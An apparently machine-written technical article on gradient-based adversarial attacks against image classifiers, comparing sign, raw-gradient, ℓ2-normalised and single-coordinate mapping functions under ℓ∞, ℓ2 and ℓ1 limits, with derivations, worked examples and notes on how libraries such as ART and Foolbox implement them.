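# Gradient-based adversarial examples and the choice of gradient mapping function

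## The general form of a gradient-based attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a model that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon". In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses calculus to work out how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error, then changes the pixels to increase the error.

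That calculation yields one number per pixel value. The number's sign indicates whether to brighten or darken the pixel, and its size measures how much the pixel matters. The best-known attack keeps the signs and discards the sizes. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), reports that several researchers have objected to this as wasteful. The objection is hard to judge because attacks that treat the sizes differently often differ in other ways too, including how much they change the image.

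### The loss and its two gradients

The image x is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on image x when the correct label is y. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

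Training differentiates this function with respect to θ, holding the images fixed, and adjusts θ so that the loss falls. An attack holds θ fixed and differentiates with respect to x, which gives the input gradient, g, with one entry for each pixel value. An entry of 0.02 means that raising that pixel value by a small amount h raises the loss by about 0.02h. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also computes all 3,072 entries of g in one backward pass through the network.

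Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both activities into one formula:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the change δ that increases the loss most, while someone training a model to withstand attacks solves the outer one. The inner problem has no exact solution for a neural network, so gradient-based attacks use an approximation called the linearised loss. Near x, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the change, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ is the sum of each entry of g multiplied by the matching entry of δ.

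### One step and many steps

The simplest attack takes a single step:

x' = x + εG(g)

Here G is the mapping function, which turns the gradient into a direction and relative size of change for each pixel, and ε (epsilon) sets how large the change may be. The formula describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "airplane" for a picture of a dog, so they compute g from the loss for "airplane" and subtract the step, x' = x − εG(g), to lower that loss.

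| Mapping | G(g) | Result for g = (3, −4, 0) | Common name of the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | sign(g) | (1, −1, 0) | Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) |
| Raw gradient | g | (3, −4, 0) | Fast gradient value |
| Gradient divided by its ℓ2 length | g / ‖g‖₂ | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | Fast gradient L2 |
| Largest coordinate only | sign of the largest entry, 0 elsewhere | (0, −1, 0) | – |

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant beyond these four, which divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry. This keeps the proportions between pixels and gives the most sensitive pixel a step of exactly ε.

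The mapping that suits an attacker depends on the norm used to measure the size of a change, most often ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1. For a change δ = (3, −4, 0), the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, 4; the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, 5; and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, 7. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so every pixel can change by up to that limit, whereas an ℓ1 limit applies to the total change across all pixels. The sign mapping fits the ℓ∞ limit, where it gives the largest possible increase in the linearised loss.

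Values of ε for different norms are not comparable. A sign step that changes all 3,072 values of a small image by ε has an ℓ∞ norm of ε, an ℓ2 norm of about 55ε, and an ℓ1 norm of 3,072ε.

A multi-step attack repeats the procedure with a smaller step and computes a fresh gradient each time:

x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + αG(g(t)) )

The step size α replaces ε as the multiplier, and g(t) is the input gradient at the current image x(t). Clipping then brings each pixel back into the allowed range. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) keep each pixel within ε of its original value and within the scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 16, a pixel that started at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255. Under an ℓ2 limit, if the total change is longer than ε, the attacker scales the whole change down to length ε.

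When this procedure uses the sign mapping and starts from the original image, it is I-FGSM, which Kurakin and his co-authors call the basic iterative method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, runs the same loop from a random point inside the allowed region, then restarts from other random points to explore more of the loss surface. It is called descent because the attack, which increases the loss, is treated as descent on the negative of the loss.

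### Three quantities that go by the name of strength

The "strength" of an attack can refer to the limit ε on the total change, the length α of each step, or the number of steps T. In a one-step attack, α equals ε and T is 1, so ε is the only setting left to choose.

In a multi-step attack, ε, α and T constrain one another. With the sign mapping, no pixel can change by more than α times T, whatever ε allows. If α is 1 and T is 5, raising ε from 8 to 16 has no effect. Kurakin and colleagues therefore made T depend on ε, setting α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and T to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, so a pixel can reach its limit with a few steps to spare. They describe the rule as a heuristic that kept the amount of computation manageable. The example code for the same attack in the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) sets ε to 4/255, α to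 1/255 and T to 4. This leaves no spare steps, so a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

Even a single paper can use "strength" in two senses. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) defines ε as the attack strength and lists α and the number of iterations as separate settings. But its summary of results for 10-step and 100-step attacks describes them as results for different attack strengths, where the phrase seems to mean T. The number of steps can matter a great deal. One defence tested in the paper, which injects random noise into the network, correctly classified 56.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images (a standard set of small colour photographs) after 10 steps of PGD but only 20.5% after 100. Another noise-based defence fell only from 61.7% to 58.6%.

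### What happens when the gradient grows a thousandfold

The mapping also changes what ε means. Multiplying a classifier's loss by 1,000 doesn't change its predictions or make it easier or harder to fool, but it makes every entry of the input gradient 1,000 times larger.

If three entries of g are 0.0002, −0.0005 and 0.0001, and ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the sign mapping moves the pixels by 8, −8 and 8, both before and after g is rescaled by a factor of 1000. Before the rescaling, the raw gradient moves them by 0.0016, −0.004 and 0.0008, and saving the image in whole pixel values rounds these changes away. After the rescaling, it moves them by 1.6, −4 and 0.8.

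With the sign mapping, ε sets the size of the change to each pixel, except for pixels whose gradient is exactly zero and pixels clipped at the limits of their range. With the raw gradient, ε is only a multiplier, so the effect of ε = 8 depends on the model and the image. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that the raw version doesn't limit the change to any single pixel, so it can produce larger local differences.

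Differences this large occur in practice, even when nobody rescales the loss. AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* lists ℓ2 lengths for the input gradients of a set of sample images, ranging from 0.003 down to 0.000002, a factor of 1,500. The images have 3,072 dimensions, and the tutorial estimates the average distance between two points in that space as between 18 and 40. A raw-gradient step with ε = 1 therefore barely moves any of the images, and it moves the one with the smallest gradient 1,500 times less than the one with the largest. Part of the reason is that cross-entropy flattens out as the probability assigned to the correct class approaches 1. With a fixed ε, raw-gradient steps therefore tend to be smallest on the images that need the largest ones. The tutorial solves this scale problem by dividing g by its ℓ2 length, which makes every step the same length for a given ε and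 preserves the proportions between pixels.

### Where the fast gradient sign method came from

The first attack on deep image classifiers was slow. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r, in ℓ2 length, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image x. They could not solve that problem exactly, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, wrong label) while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that estimates the function's curvature as it goes. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. They had to search over c as well, and each value they tried required another optimisation with many gradient computations. Still, they found a visually close adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they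 studied.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the L-BFGS search for the smallest change that alters the label with a formula. Its fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fixes the maximum size of the change, ε, in advance and linearises the loss. The change that most increases the linearised loss under an ℓ∞ limit is then ε·sign(g). Computing it takes one backpropagation pass, but the result isn't guaranteed to change the label.

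"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies its choice of the ℓ∞ limit by the precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. The paper argues that a sensible classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that precision. In its best-known example, a perturbation with an ε of 0.007 caused GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, to label a panda as a gibbon. That ε corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers.

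Speed mattered partly for a theoretical reason. Goodfellow and his co-authors suspected that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too much like linear functions, whereas many researchers had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. If a crude linear approximation was enough to make the networks misclassify inputs, that supported the linear explanation.

The practical reason for a faster attack was adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it trains. Szegedy's group had early signs that this helped. But the model keeps changing, so training requires a constant supply of new examples, and running an L-BFGS search for each one made extensive experiments impractical. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could attack the current version of the model at every update. Fast attacks also made large evaluations practical.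 By 2016, Kurakin's team was running several methods at several values of ε on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the main large-scale benchmark for image recognition.

### Known models, unknown models and the measurement of success

The attacker needs the model's parameters to compute g. An attack that uses the gradients of the model it is meant to fool is a white-box attack. An attacker without access to the parameters can use a transfer attack, which computes the adversarial example on a different model (the surrogate) in the hope that it also fools the target model (the victim).

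Szegedy and colleagues found early on that attacks transfer between networks better than one might expect. They altered images of handwritten digits until a network with two hidden layers of 200 units misclassified them all. The same images caused 20.3% errors in a separately trained network with two layers of 100 units, while random noise of larger average size caused none. Still, 20.3% is far below 100%, and an attack that works very well on the surrogate may be mediocre on the victim.

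Two measures of an attack's success are common. The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, and robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack has a higher success rate and leaves the model with lower robust accuracy. The two do not always add up to 100%. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 90 while the other 10 stay wrong, robust accuracy is 30%. The success rate is 70% if every misclassified image counts, but 67% if only the images that the model originally classified correctly are considered. The success rate of a targeted attack is often lower still, because only misclassifications as the target class count.

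### One family under several names

Most researchers run these attacks from software libraries, which group them differently. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), implements several mappings in a single class called FastGradientMethod. The user's choice of norm determines G, which is the sign for ℓ∞ and the gradient divided by its own ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm for the other two. The developers acknowledge that the word "sign" applies only to the ℓ∞ version but call all of them FGSM for simplicity, so an "ℓ2 FGSM" result from this library involves no sign function. The ℓ1 version spreads the change over all pixels in proportion to the gradient, unlike the largest-coordinate mapping. The toolbox calls ε the attack strength and has a separate parameter, ε_step, which is α in the multi-step attacks. In an optional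 mode of the one-step attack, ε_step is instead the increment by which the program raises ε until the attack succeeds.

Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, give the FGSM update as x + ε·g, without the sign function. The omission is probably a slip, but the formula as printed describes the raw-gradient attack, in which ε has a quite different meaning.

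*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) gives the attack for each mapping its own name. GradientAttack uses the raw gradient, GradientSignAttack (also available as FGSM) uses the sign, and each has an iterative counterpart. Foolbox treats ε as a step size and automatically searches for the smallest value that produces an adversarial example. This removes the scale problem for one-step attacks. If the gradient grows a thousandfold, the search finds an ε a thousand times smaller and produces the same image. The figure to report is then the size of the smallest successful change, measured by a distance the user must still choose: mean squared, mean absolute, ℓ∞, or a count of altered values.

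## Which mapping is optimal for a single step

A single-step attacker wants the change δ that most increases the linearised loss, L(x) + g·δ, while keeping the norm of δ at most ε. Since L(x) does not depend on δ, this means maximising g·δ within that limit. Each of the three common norms leads to a different mapping.

Goodfellow and colleagues stated the optimal mapping for the ℓ∞ norm without deriving it. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) derived it from the linearised loss and presented the mappings for ℓ2 and ℓ1 alongside it. The paper treats all three as steepest ascent, which means moving in the direction where a function rises fastest per unit of distance. The norm defines the unit of distance, so the direction depends on the norm.

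### Three limits and three mappings

An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the sum g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … can be maximized one pixel at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as large as the limit permits, so δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ) and the term equals ε|gᵢ|. The total gain is ε‖g‖₁. The size of gᵢ affects how much the attacker gains from a pixel, but not how far the attacker should move it. Moving even a pixel with a tiny gradient entry increases the loss, and it doesn't reduce how far the other pixels can move.

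Under an ℓ2 limit, a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. The gain g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient g and the change δ. It is largest when δ has the full length ε and θ is zero, so the optimal change is δ = εg/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient entry still changes, but in proportion to that entry. Because the ℓ2 norm squares each change, each further increase to one pixel uses up more of the limit than the last, so changing the less sensitive pixels too increases the gain.

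An ℓ1 limit has no such penalty. Moving a pixel from 0.3 to 0.4 uses as much of the limit as moving it from 0 to 0.1, so the attacker should put the whole change into the pixel with the largest absolute gradient entry. A short chain of inequalities proves it:

g·δ ≤ Σ|gᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ‖g‖∞ Σ|δᵢ| ≤ ε‖g‖∞

A single change of size ε at the largest entry, in the direction of that entry's sign, reaches the bound. If several entries tie for largest, any split of ε between them does equally well.

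Whether the sign function wastes information depends on the limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker who trusts the linearised loss has no use for the sizes of the gradient's components. Under the other two limits, discarding them makes the step less effective. The gradient direction is optimal only under an ℓ2 limit, so a sign step's departure from that direction is not a flaw in itself.

### The dual norm and the general formula

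Whichever norm limits δ, the best possible gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient g. For a given norm, the dual norm of g is the largest value of g·t over all vectors t whose norm is at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

These three norms belong to the ℓp family, in which the norm of δ is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p) for any p ≥ 1. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, which is why the maximum is called ℓ∞. The dual of ℓp is ℓp*, where p* = p/(p−1). Hölder's inequality gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖p*‖δ‖p, so no change within the limit can gain more than ε‖g‖p*.

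Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, give the step that reaches this bound:

δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖p*)^(1/(p−1))

The sign, absolute value and power apply to each entry separately. The derivation uses Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for maximising a function under a constraint. The best δ must use the whole limit, since otherwise the attacker could enlarge it and increase the loss further. Shifting a little of the change from one pixel to another can't increase the loss either, so the ratio of the extra loss from moving a pixel slightly further, |gᵢ|, to the extra norm must be the same for every pixel. The extra norm is proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1), so |δᵢ| must be proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). Dividing by ‖g‖p* then gives the change a norm of exactly ε, and sign(g) sets the direction for each pixel.

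The three earlier answers are special cases:

- As p goes to infinity, the exponent 1/(p−1) goes to 0. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, which leaves ε·sign(g).
- At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and p* is also 2. Since sign(g)·|g| is just g, the step is εg/‖g‖₂.
- As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and ‖g‖p* approaches the largest absolute entry. The ratio for every smaller entry is below 1, so its power shrinks to 0, and only the largest entry survives.

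Lyu and colleagues' separate formula for p = 1 omits the absolute value and the sign. Taken literally, it selects the largest positive entry and always raises that pixel. For g = (3, −4, 0), this would gain 3ε when 4ε is possible. The omission does not affect the general formula.

For values of p between these cases, the mapping partly discards the sizes of the gradient entries. If one entry is 30 times as large as another, its change is 900 times as large at p = 1.5, 30 times at p = 2, and about 5.5 times at p = 3. At p = ∞, both changes are the same size.

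The same mathematics underlies some of the algorithms that train neural networks, which use the gradient with respect to the weights. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, point out that the widely used Adam algorithm takes a sign step when its running averages are turned off, and that a sign step is steepest descent under the ℓ∞ norm.

### A worked example

For example, an input with four values might have the gradient g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1), whose ℓ1 norm is 4.6, ℓ2 norm is about 3.2, and ℓ∞ norm is 3. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which gains 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.46. This step also exactly meets an ℓ2 limit of 0.2 and an ℓ1 limit of 0.4. The table shows how much each direction gains when the attacker scales it to each limit.

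| Direction of the step | Gain with ℓ∞ limit 0.1 | Gain with ℓ2 limit 0.2 | Gain with ℓ1 limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Gradient | 0.342 | 0.641 | 0.892 |
| Largest coordinate only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The sign step is the same in all three columns, but it is the best choice in the first and the worst in the other two. Under the ℓ1 limit, it gains less than 40% as much as the single-coordinate step because it puts three quarters of the change into the three less sensitive values.

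The 0.892 in the last column is the gain from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's ℓ1 step, as Nicolae and colleagues documented it. The step multiplies g/‖g‖₁ by the limit, which gives (0.261, −0.087, 0.043, 0.009) in the example. This satisfies the limit, but it is proportional to the gradient, as the best step under an ℓ2 limit would be, so it gains about a quarter less than the maximum of 1.2.

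The GitHub bug report *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1* raised the problem and used Hölder's inequality to show that the single-coordinate step is better. It misstates the old step's gain per unit of ε as ‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁ instead of ‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁, but its conclusion holds. Élie Goudout then proposed new code in GitHub's *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*. The code changes a single coordinate for ℓ1 and uses a general formula with exponent p*/p = 1/(p−1) for other norms.

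The release notes for Trusted-AI's *ART 1.18.0*, a later version of the toolbox, list this proposal as a fix to gradient scaling in PGD for norms other than ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Results for ℓ1 attacks from earlier versions may therefore understate how vulnerable a model is. For a general p, the best single step has a formula, but a multi-step attack also has to find the nearest point inside the limit after each step. This takes an iterative search, which Goudout left out of the proposal.

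### How tiny changes add up

The gain of ε‖g‖₁ also underlies an argument for why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model whose score, w·x, is a weighted sum of n input values. The gradient of the score is w, so if the average absolute weight is m, a step of ε·sign(w) raises the score by εmn. The change in score therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

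Suppose m is 0.02 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel value by ε then changes the score by about 0.0006, which is negligible. These changes add up to 1.9 across the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, and to 94 across the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers.

The changes add up like this only because each has the right sign. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most would cancel. With weights of similar size, the typical total would be about εm√n, which is 55 times smaller than the sign step's effect for the smaller image and 388 times smaller for the larger one.

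Lyu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and searched along the gradient for the smallest change that altered each correct prediction. These changes had an average ℓ2 length of 0.27. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel has almost the same length, about 0.28, but it raised the error rate by only 0.07 percentage points.

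The norm determines how fast the effect grows with image size. With a fixed ℓ∞ limit, the gain ε‖w‖₁ grows in proportion to n. With a fixed ℓ2 limit and weights of similar size, ε‖w‖₂ grows only with √n, and with a fixed ℓ1 limit, ε‖w‖∞ doesn't grow at all. The dimension argument therefore depends on the attacker being allowed to change every pixel by the same small amount, however many pixels there are.

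Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument considers the growth of the change in the score but not the growth of the original score. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the original score w·x also grows in proportion to n. The change then stays the same size relative to the score, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

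Tanay and Griffin tested this by training a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens, once on the original 28 by 28 MNIST images and once on versions enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation, with some added noise. The enlarged images had more than fifty times as many pixels, but both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took steps along the gradient with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, which is easily visible.

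The test shows that more pixels do not by themselves make a model more vulnerable, but this may not hold for images with more real detail. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged digit are nearly identical, so their contributions to w·x add up just as the attacker's changes do. If the contributions of the extra pixels partly cancelled, w·x would grow more slowly than εmn, and the dimension argument would be stronger.

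Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem in 10,000 dimensions with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 image was random noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier gave the left half weights near 0 and the right half equal weights. The effects of small changes to many pixels still add up, but an attacker has to change every pixel in the right half by about 0.5 to reach the boundary between the classes. That turns the right half grey, and a person would also see the image as halfway between the two classes.

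So a linear model in many dimensions can be vulnerable to imperceptible changes, but not always. This weakens the case that linearity fully explains adversarial examples. The derivation of the sign step still holds, because it only establishes the best change for any gradient, not whether that change is enough to alter the model's prediction.

### How long a sign step is

A sign step changes each of D values by ε, so its ℓ2 length is ε√D. At ε = 8/255, the length is about 1.74 for a 32 by 32 colour image and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 one.

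For the smaller image, 1.74 is about the length of a change that takes three of the 3,072 values from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone. For the larger image, the equivalent is 148 of the 150,528 values. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of this size could make a faint change everywhere, a drastic change to a few pixels, or anything in between.

To be equally strict for different image sizes, an ℓ2 limit has to grow with √D, where D is the number of values in an image. When Lyu and colleagues moved from MNIST, which has 784 values per image, to CIFAR-10, which has 3072, they multiplied their ℓ2 limit of 1 by √(3072/784) and rounded the result to 2. Both limits allow a root-mean-square change of about 0.036 per value, or roughly 9/255.

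A sign step has a larger linearised gain than a gradient step with the same ℓ∞ norm, as in the first column of the table above, but a smaller one than a gradient step with the same ℓ2 norm. As long as the linearised loss is accurate, the norm researchers use to match step lengths therefore determines which mapping increases the loss more.

Neither norm is clearly the right one for images. Tanay and Griffin call the ℓ∞ norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice. Changing one corner pixel by ε has the same ℓ∞ norm as changing every pixel by ε, although people would hardly see the two changes as equal. Tanay and Griffin used the ℓ2 norm for their own attacks, so they stepped along the gradient.

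### Where the result stops holding

The results so far use the linearised loss, which ignores curvature. The next term in the expansion of the real loss is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Doubling ε doubles the gain g·δ but quadruples this term, so for a smooth loss the error of the linearised version is of order ε². The term can also grow with the number of pixels. If the curvature is at most h in any direction, the term can be as large as ½hε²D for a sign step. At ε = 8/255, ε²D is about 3 for the smaller colour image and 148 for the larger one.

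For a small enough ε, each mapping is the best choice under its own limit. The derivation does not guarantee that 8/255 is small enough for a particular network. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, which creates kinks where the gradient jumps. Once a step crosses a kink, the error can grow in proportion to the distance travelled beyond it, which is faster than the ε² rule suggests.

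The curvature of the loss makes no difference to the best step for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for this model. The loss depends on the image only through the score, and it always rises as the score moves towards the wrong class, so the change that moves the score furthest in that direction raises the loss most. With an ε of 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, FGSM raised a logistic regression model's error rate on MNIST threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

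The linearised loss can still badly misjudge the size of the gain. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the step moves the score by 2 towards the wrong class. The linearised loss rises by 0.2, but the actual loss rises by 0.49. Lyu and colleagues derive an approximate second-order term for the ℓ2 step under cross-entropy, equal to half the square of the linearised gain. Here that term adds only 0.02, because the approximation ignores the curvature of the predicted probability.

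This exactness does not extend to all linear models. With three or more classes there are several weight vectors, and Goodfellow and colleagues observe that one change usually can't align with all of them. Lyu and colleagues make a similar point about linear regression with several outputs, where no simple formula gives the change that pushes the prediction furthest from its target.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which can complicate the choice of mapping, but not under an ℓ∞ limit. Each pixel then still has its own separate range, so taking the sign step and clipping it gives the best change for the linearised loss. On MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to fully black or fully white, clipping cancels most of the change wherever the gradient points out of the range.

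Clipping an ℓ2 step makes it shorter than the limit ε. The best step would move the unclipped pixels further, still in proportion to their gradient entries, until the total length reached ε again.

Under an ℓ1 limit, the single-coordinate step may be impossible because a pixel value can change by at most 1. For example, a sign step of 8/255 on a 32 by 32 colour image has an ℓ1 norm of about 96. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 96 should move the value with the largest absolute gradient entry as far as it will go, then the next largest, and so on until the total change reaches 96. This takes at least 96 values, and usually more, because most values start between 0 and 1 and can't change by a full 1.

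Some gradient entries may be exactly zero. Lyu and colleagues define sign(0) as 0, so those pixels don't change. Under an ℓ∞ limit, changing them by any amount up to ε would give the same linearised gain, so the sign step is then only one of many optimal steps. Those steps can differ in their effect on the real loss, but the gradient can't be used to choose between them. An entry of 0.000001, however, gets the full step of ε, even if its sign comes from rounding error. If the whole gradient is zero, which can happen when a model is so confident that the computed values round to zero, the sign step does nothing and the ℓ2 formula divides zero by zero.

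## What theory says about repeated sign steps

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the sign mapping gives the best single step for the linearised loss. A multi-step attack computes a new gradient after every small step, so other mappings could do better.

### The angle between the gradient and its sign

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, object that the sign function turns the attack away from the gradient. They measure the deviation by the cosine of the angle θ between g and sign(g). If all D entries of g are non-zero, this is

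cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√D ‖g‖₂)

The cosine of the angle θ between g and its sign vector is 1 when every entry of g has the same absolute size, and it falls towards 1/√D as one entry comes to dominate. On the linearised loss, the gain from a step of a given ℓ2 length is proportional to the cosine of its angle with g, so a step along g gains 1/cos θ times as much as a sign step of equal length. Cheng and colleagues replace each sign step with a step of equal length along g, then clip the result to the ℓ∞ limit.

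Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a similar criticism in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*. They point out that the sign function allows only eight directions for two pixels. Four of those require a gradient entry of exactly zero, so usually only the other four occur in practice.

The sign step typically deviates substantially from the direction of the gradient g. If the entries of g followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine between the two directions would be about 0.80 for a large image, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. A step of equal length along g would then gain 25% more than the sign step.

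But a step along the gradient with the same ℓ2 length as the sign step can exceed the ℓ∞ limit. In the earlier example, g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) with a limit of 0.1, the sign step has a cosine of 0.718 with the gradient and gains 0.46, while the equal-length step along g gains 0.641. That step is (0.187, −0.062, 0.031, 0.006), so its first value is almost twice the limit. Clipping that value to 0.1 reduces the gain to 0.379. The clipped step has a cosine of 0.968 with the gradient, but it gains less than the sign step because it is only 0.122 long, compared with 0.2.

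Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that clipping complicates their case, and they treat it only qualitatively. They argue that a clipped step is likely to stay closer to g than a sign step, and they conclude that it gains more overall. In this example, the first claim is true and the second is false. The same happens with normally distributed entries, where the clipped step gains about 14% less than the sign step. (These checks are direct calculations on the linearised loss, not results from their paper.)

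They also correctly note that α is usually much smaller than ε, so clipping has little effect in the first few steps, but the attack's success depends on its final point.

### If the loss were exactly linear

If the loss is linear, its gradient g is the same everywhere, so T sign steps of size ε/T add up to ε·sign(g), the point with the highest loss in the allowed region. No other mapping can reach a higher loss within that region, however many steps it takes. This follows directly from the one-step derivation, although neither Cheng's nor Yuan's group discusses it.

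When the example is split into four steps, each sign step moves every value by 0.025 and gains 0.115. A step of equal length along g gains 0.160 at first, so after two steps the gradient attack has gained 0.320 and the sign attack 0.230. The gradient attack's first value then reaches the limit, and its later steps gain less. It is still ahead after three steps, by 0.359 to 0.345, but after four the sign attack is ahead by 0.460 to 0.379. The gradient attack would need 65 steps to match the sign attack's gain, because its last value moves by only 0.0016 per step.

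The gradient attack can reach a higher loss than the sign attack on a linear loss if both stop before the sign attack has reached the perturbation limit. Once the sign attack has enough steps, any advantage for another mapping on the same model has to come from curvature. A direct calculation also bounds this advantage. If the real loss differs from the linearised loss by at most R anywhere in the allowed region, no attack can reach a loss more than 2R above the loss after the single step ε·sign(g).

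This is a problem for Cheng and colleagues' argument, which drops the higher-order terms of the loss and assumes that the gradient does not change rapidly in a small region. The better those assumptions hold across the whole region, the closer the loss is to linear, and the less any mapping can improve on the sign.

An advantage could also come from attacking a different victim model. Suppose the surrogate has the gradient g above, while the victim has a linear loss with gradient (2, −1, −0.8, −0.5). The signs of the two gradients agree in the first two entries and disagree in the last two. The sign step raises the victim's loss by only 0.17, because it moves the last two values the wrong way by the full 0.1. The clipped gradient step moves them less and raises the loss by 0.234. Smaller moves would help in general only if the surrogate's small entries tended to have the wrong sign for the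 victim. If those signs were less reliable but still right more often than wrong, weighted by their effect on the loss, moving those pixels the full distance would still increase the loss on average.

### Why sign steps can fail to converge

Curvature can prevent sign steps from ever reaching the best point. The clearest examples come from research on model training. In *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019) studied signSGD, which moves each weight a fixed distance against the sign of its gradient. They constructed functions on which signSGD never reaches the minimum, even though the functions are convex and so have no misleading local minima. SignSGD lowers a function, as a targeted attacker lowers the loss for the desired class.

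Their simplest example uses noisy gradients to minimize x/4 on the interval from −1 to 1, so x should decrease. Each sampled gradient is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. These average to the true gradient, 1/4, so ordinary gradient descent decreases x on average. But the sign is negative three times out of four, so signSGD increases x on average.

A second example has no noise. One version of its function is

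f(x₁, x₂) = ½|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|

with its minimum of 0 at the origin. At (1.5, 0.5) the gradient is (1.5, −0.5), so a sign step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount. On the other side of the line x₁ = x₂, the gradient is (−0.5, 1.5), and the sign step goes straight back. On the line itself there is a kink, and Karimireddy and colleagues use the gradient from one of the two sides. The sum x₁ + x₂ therefore stays at 2 whatever the step sizes, and f never falls below 1. A step along the full gradient reduces the sum every time.

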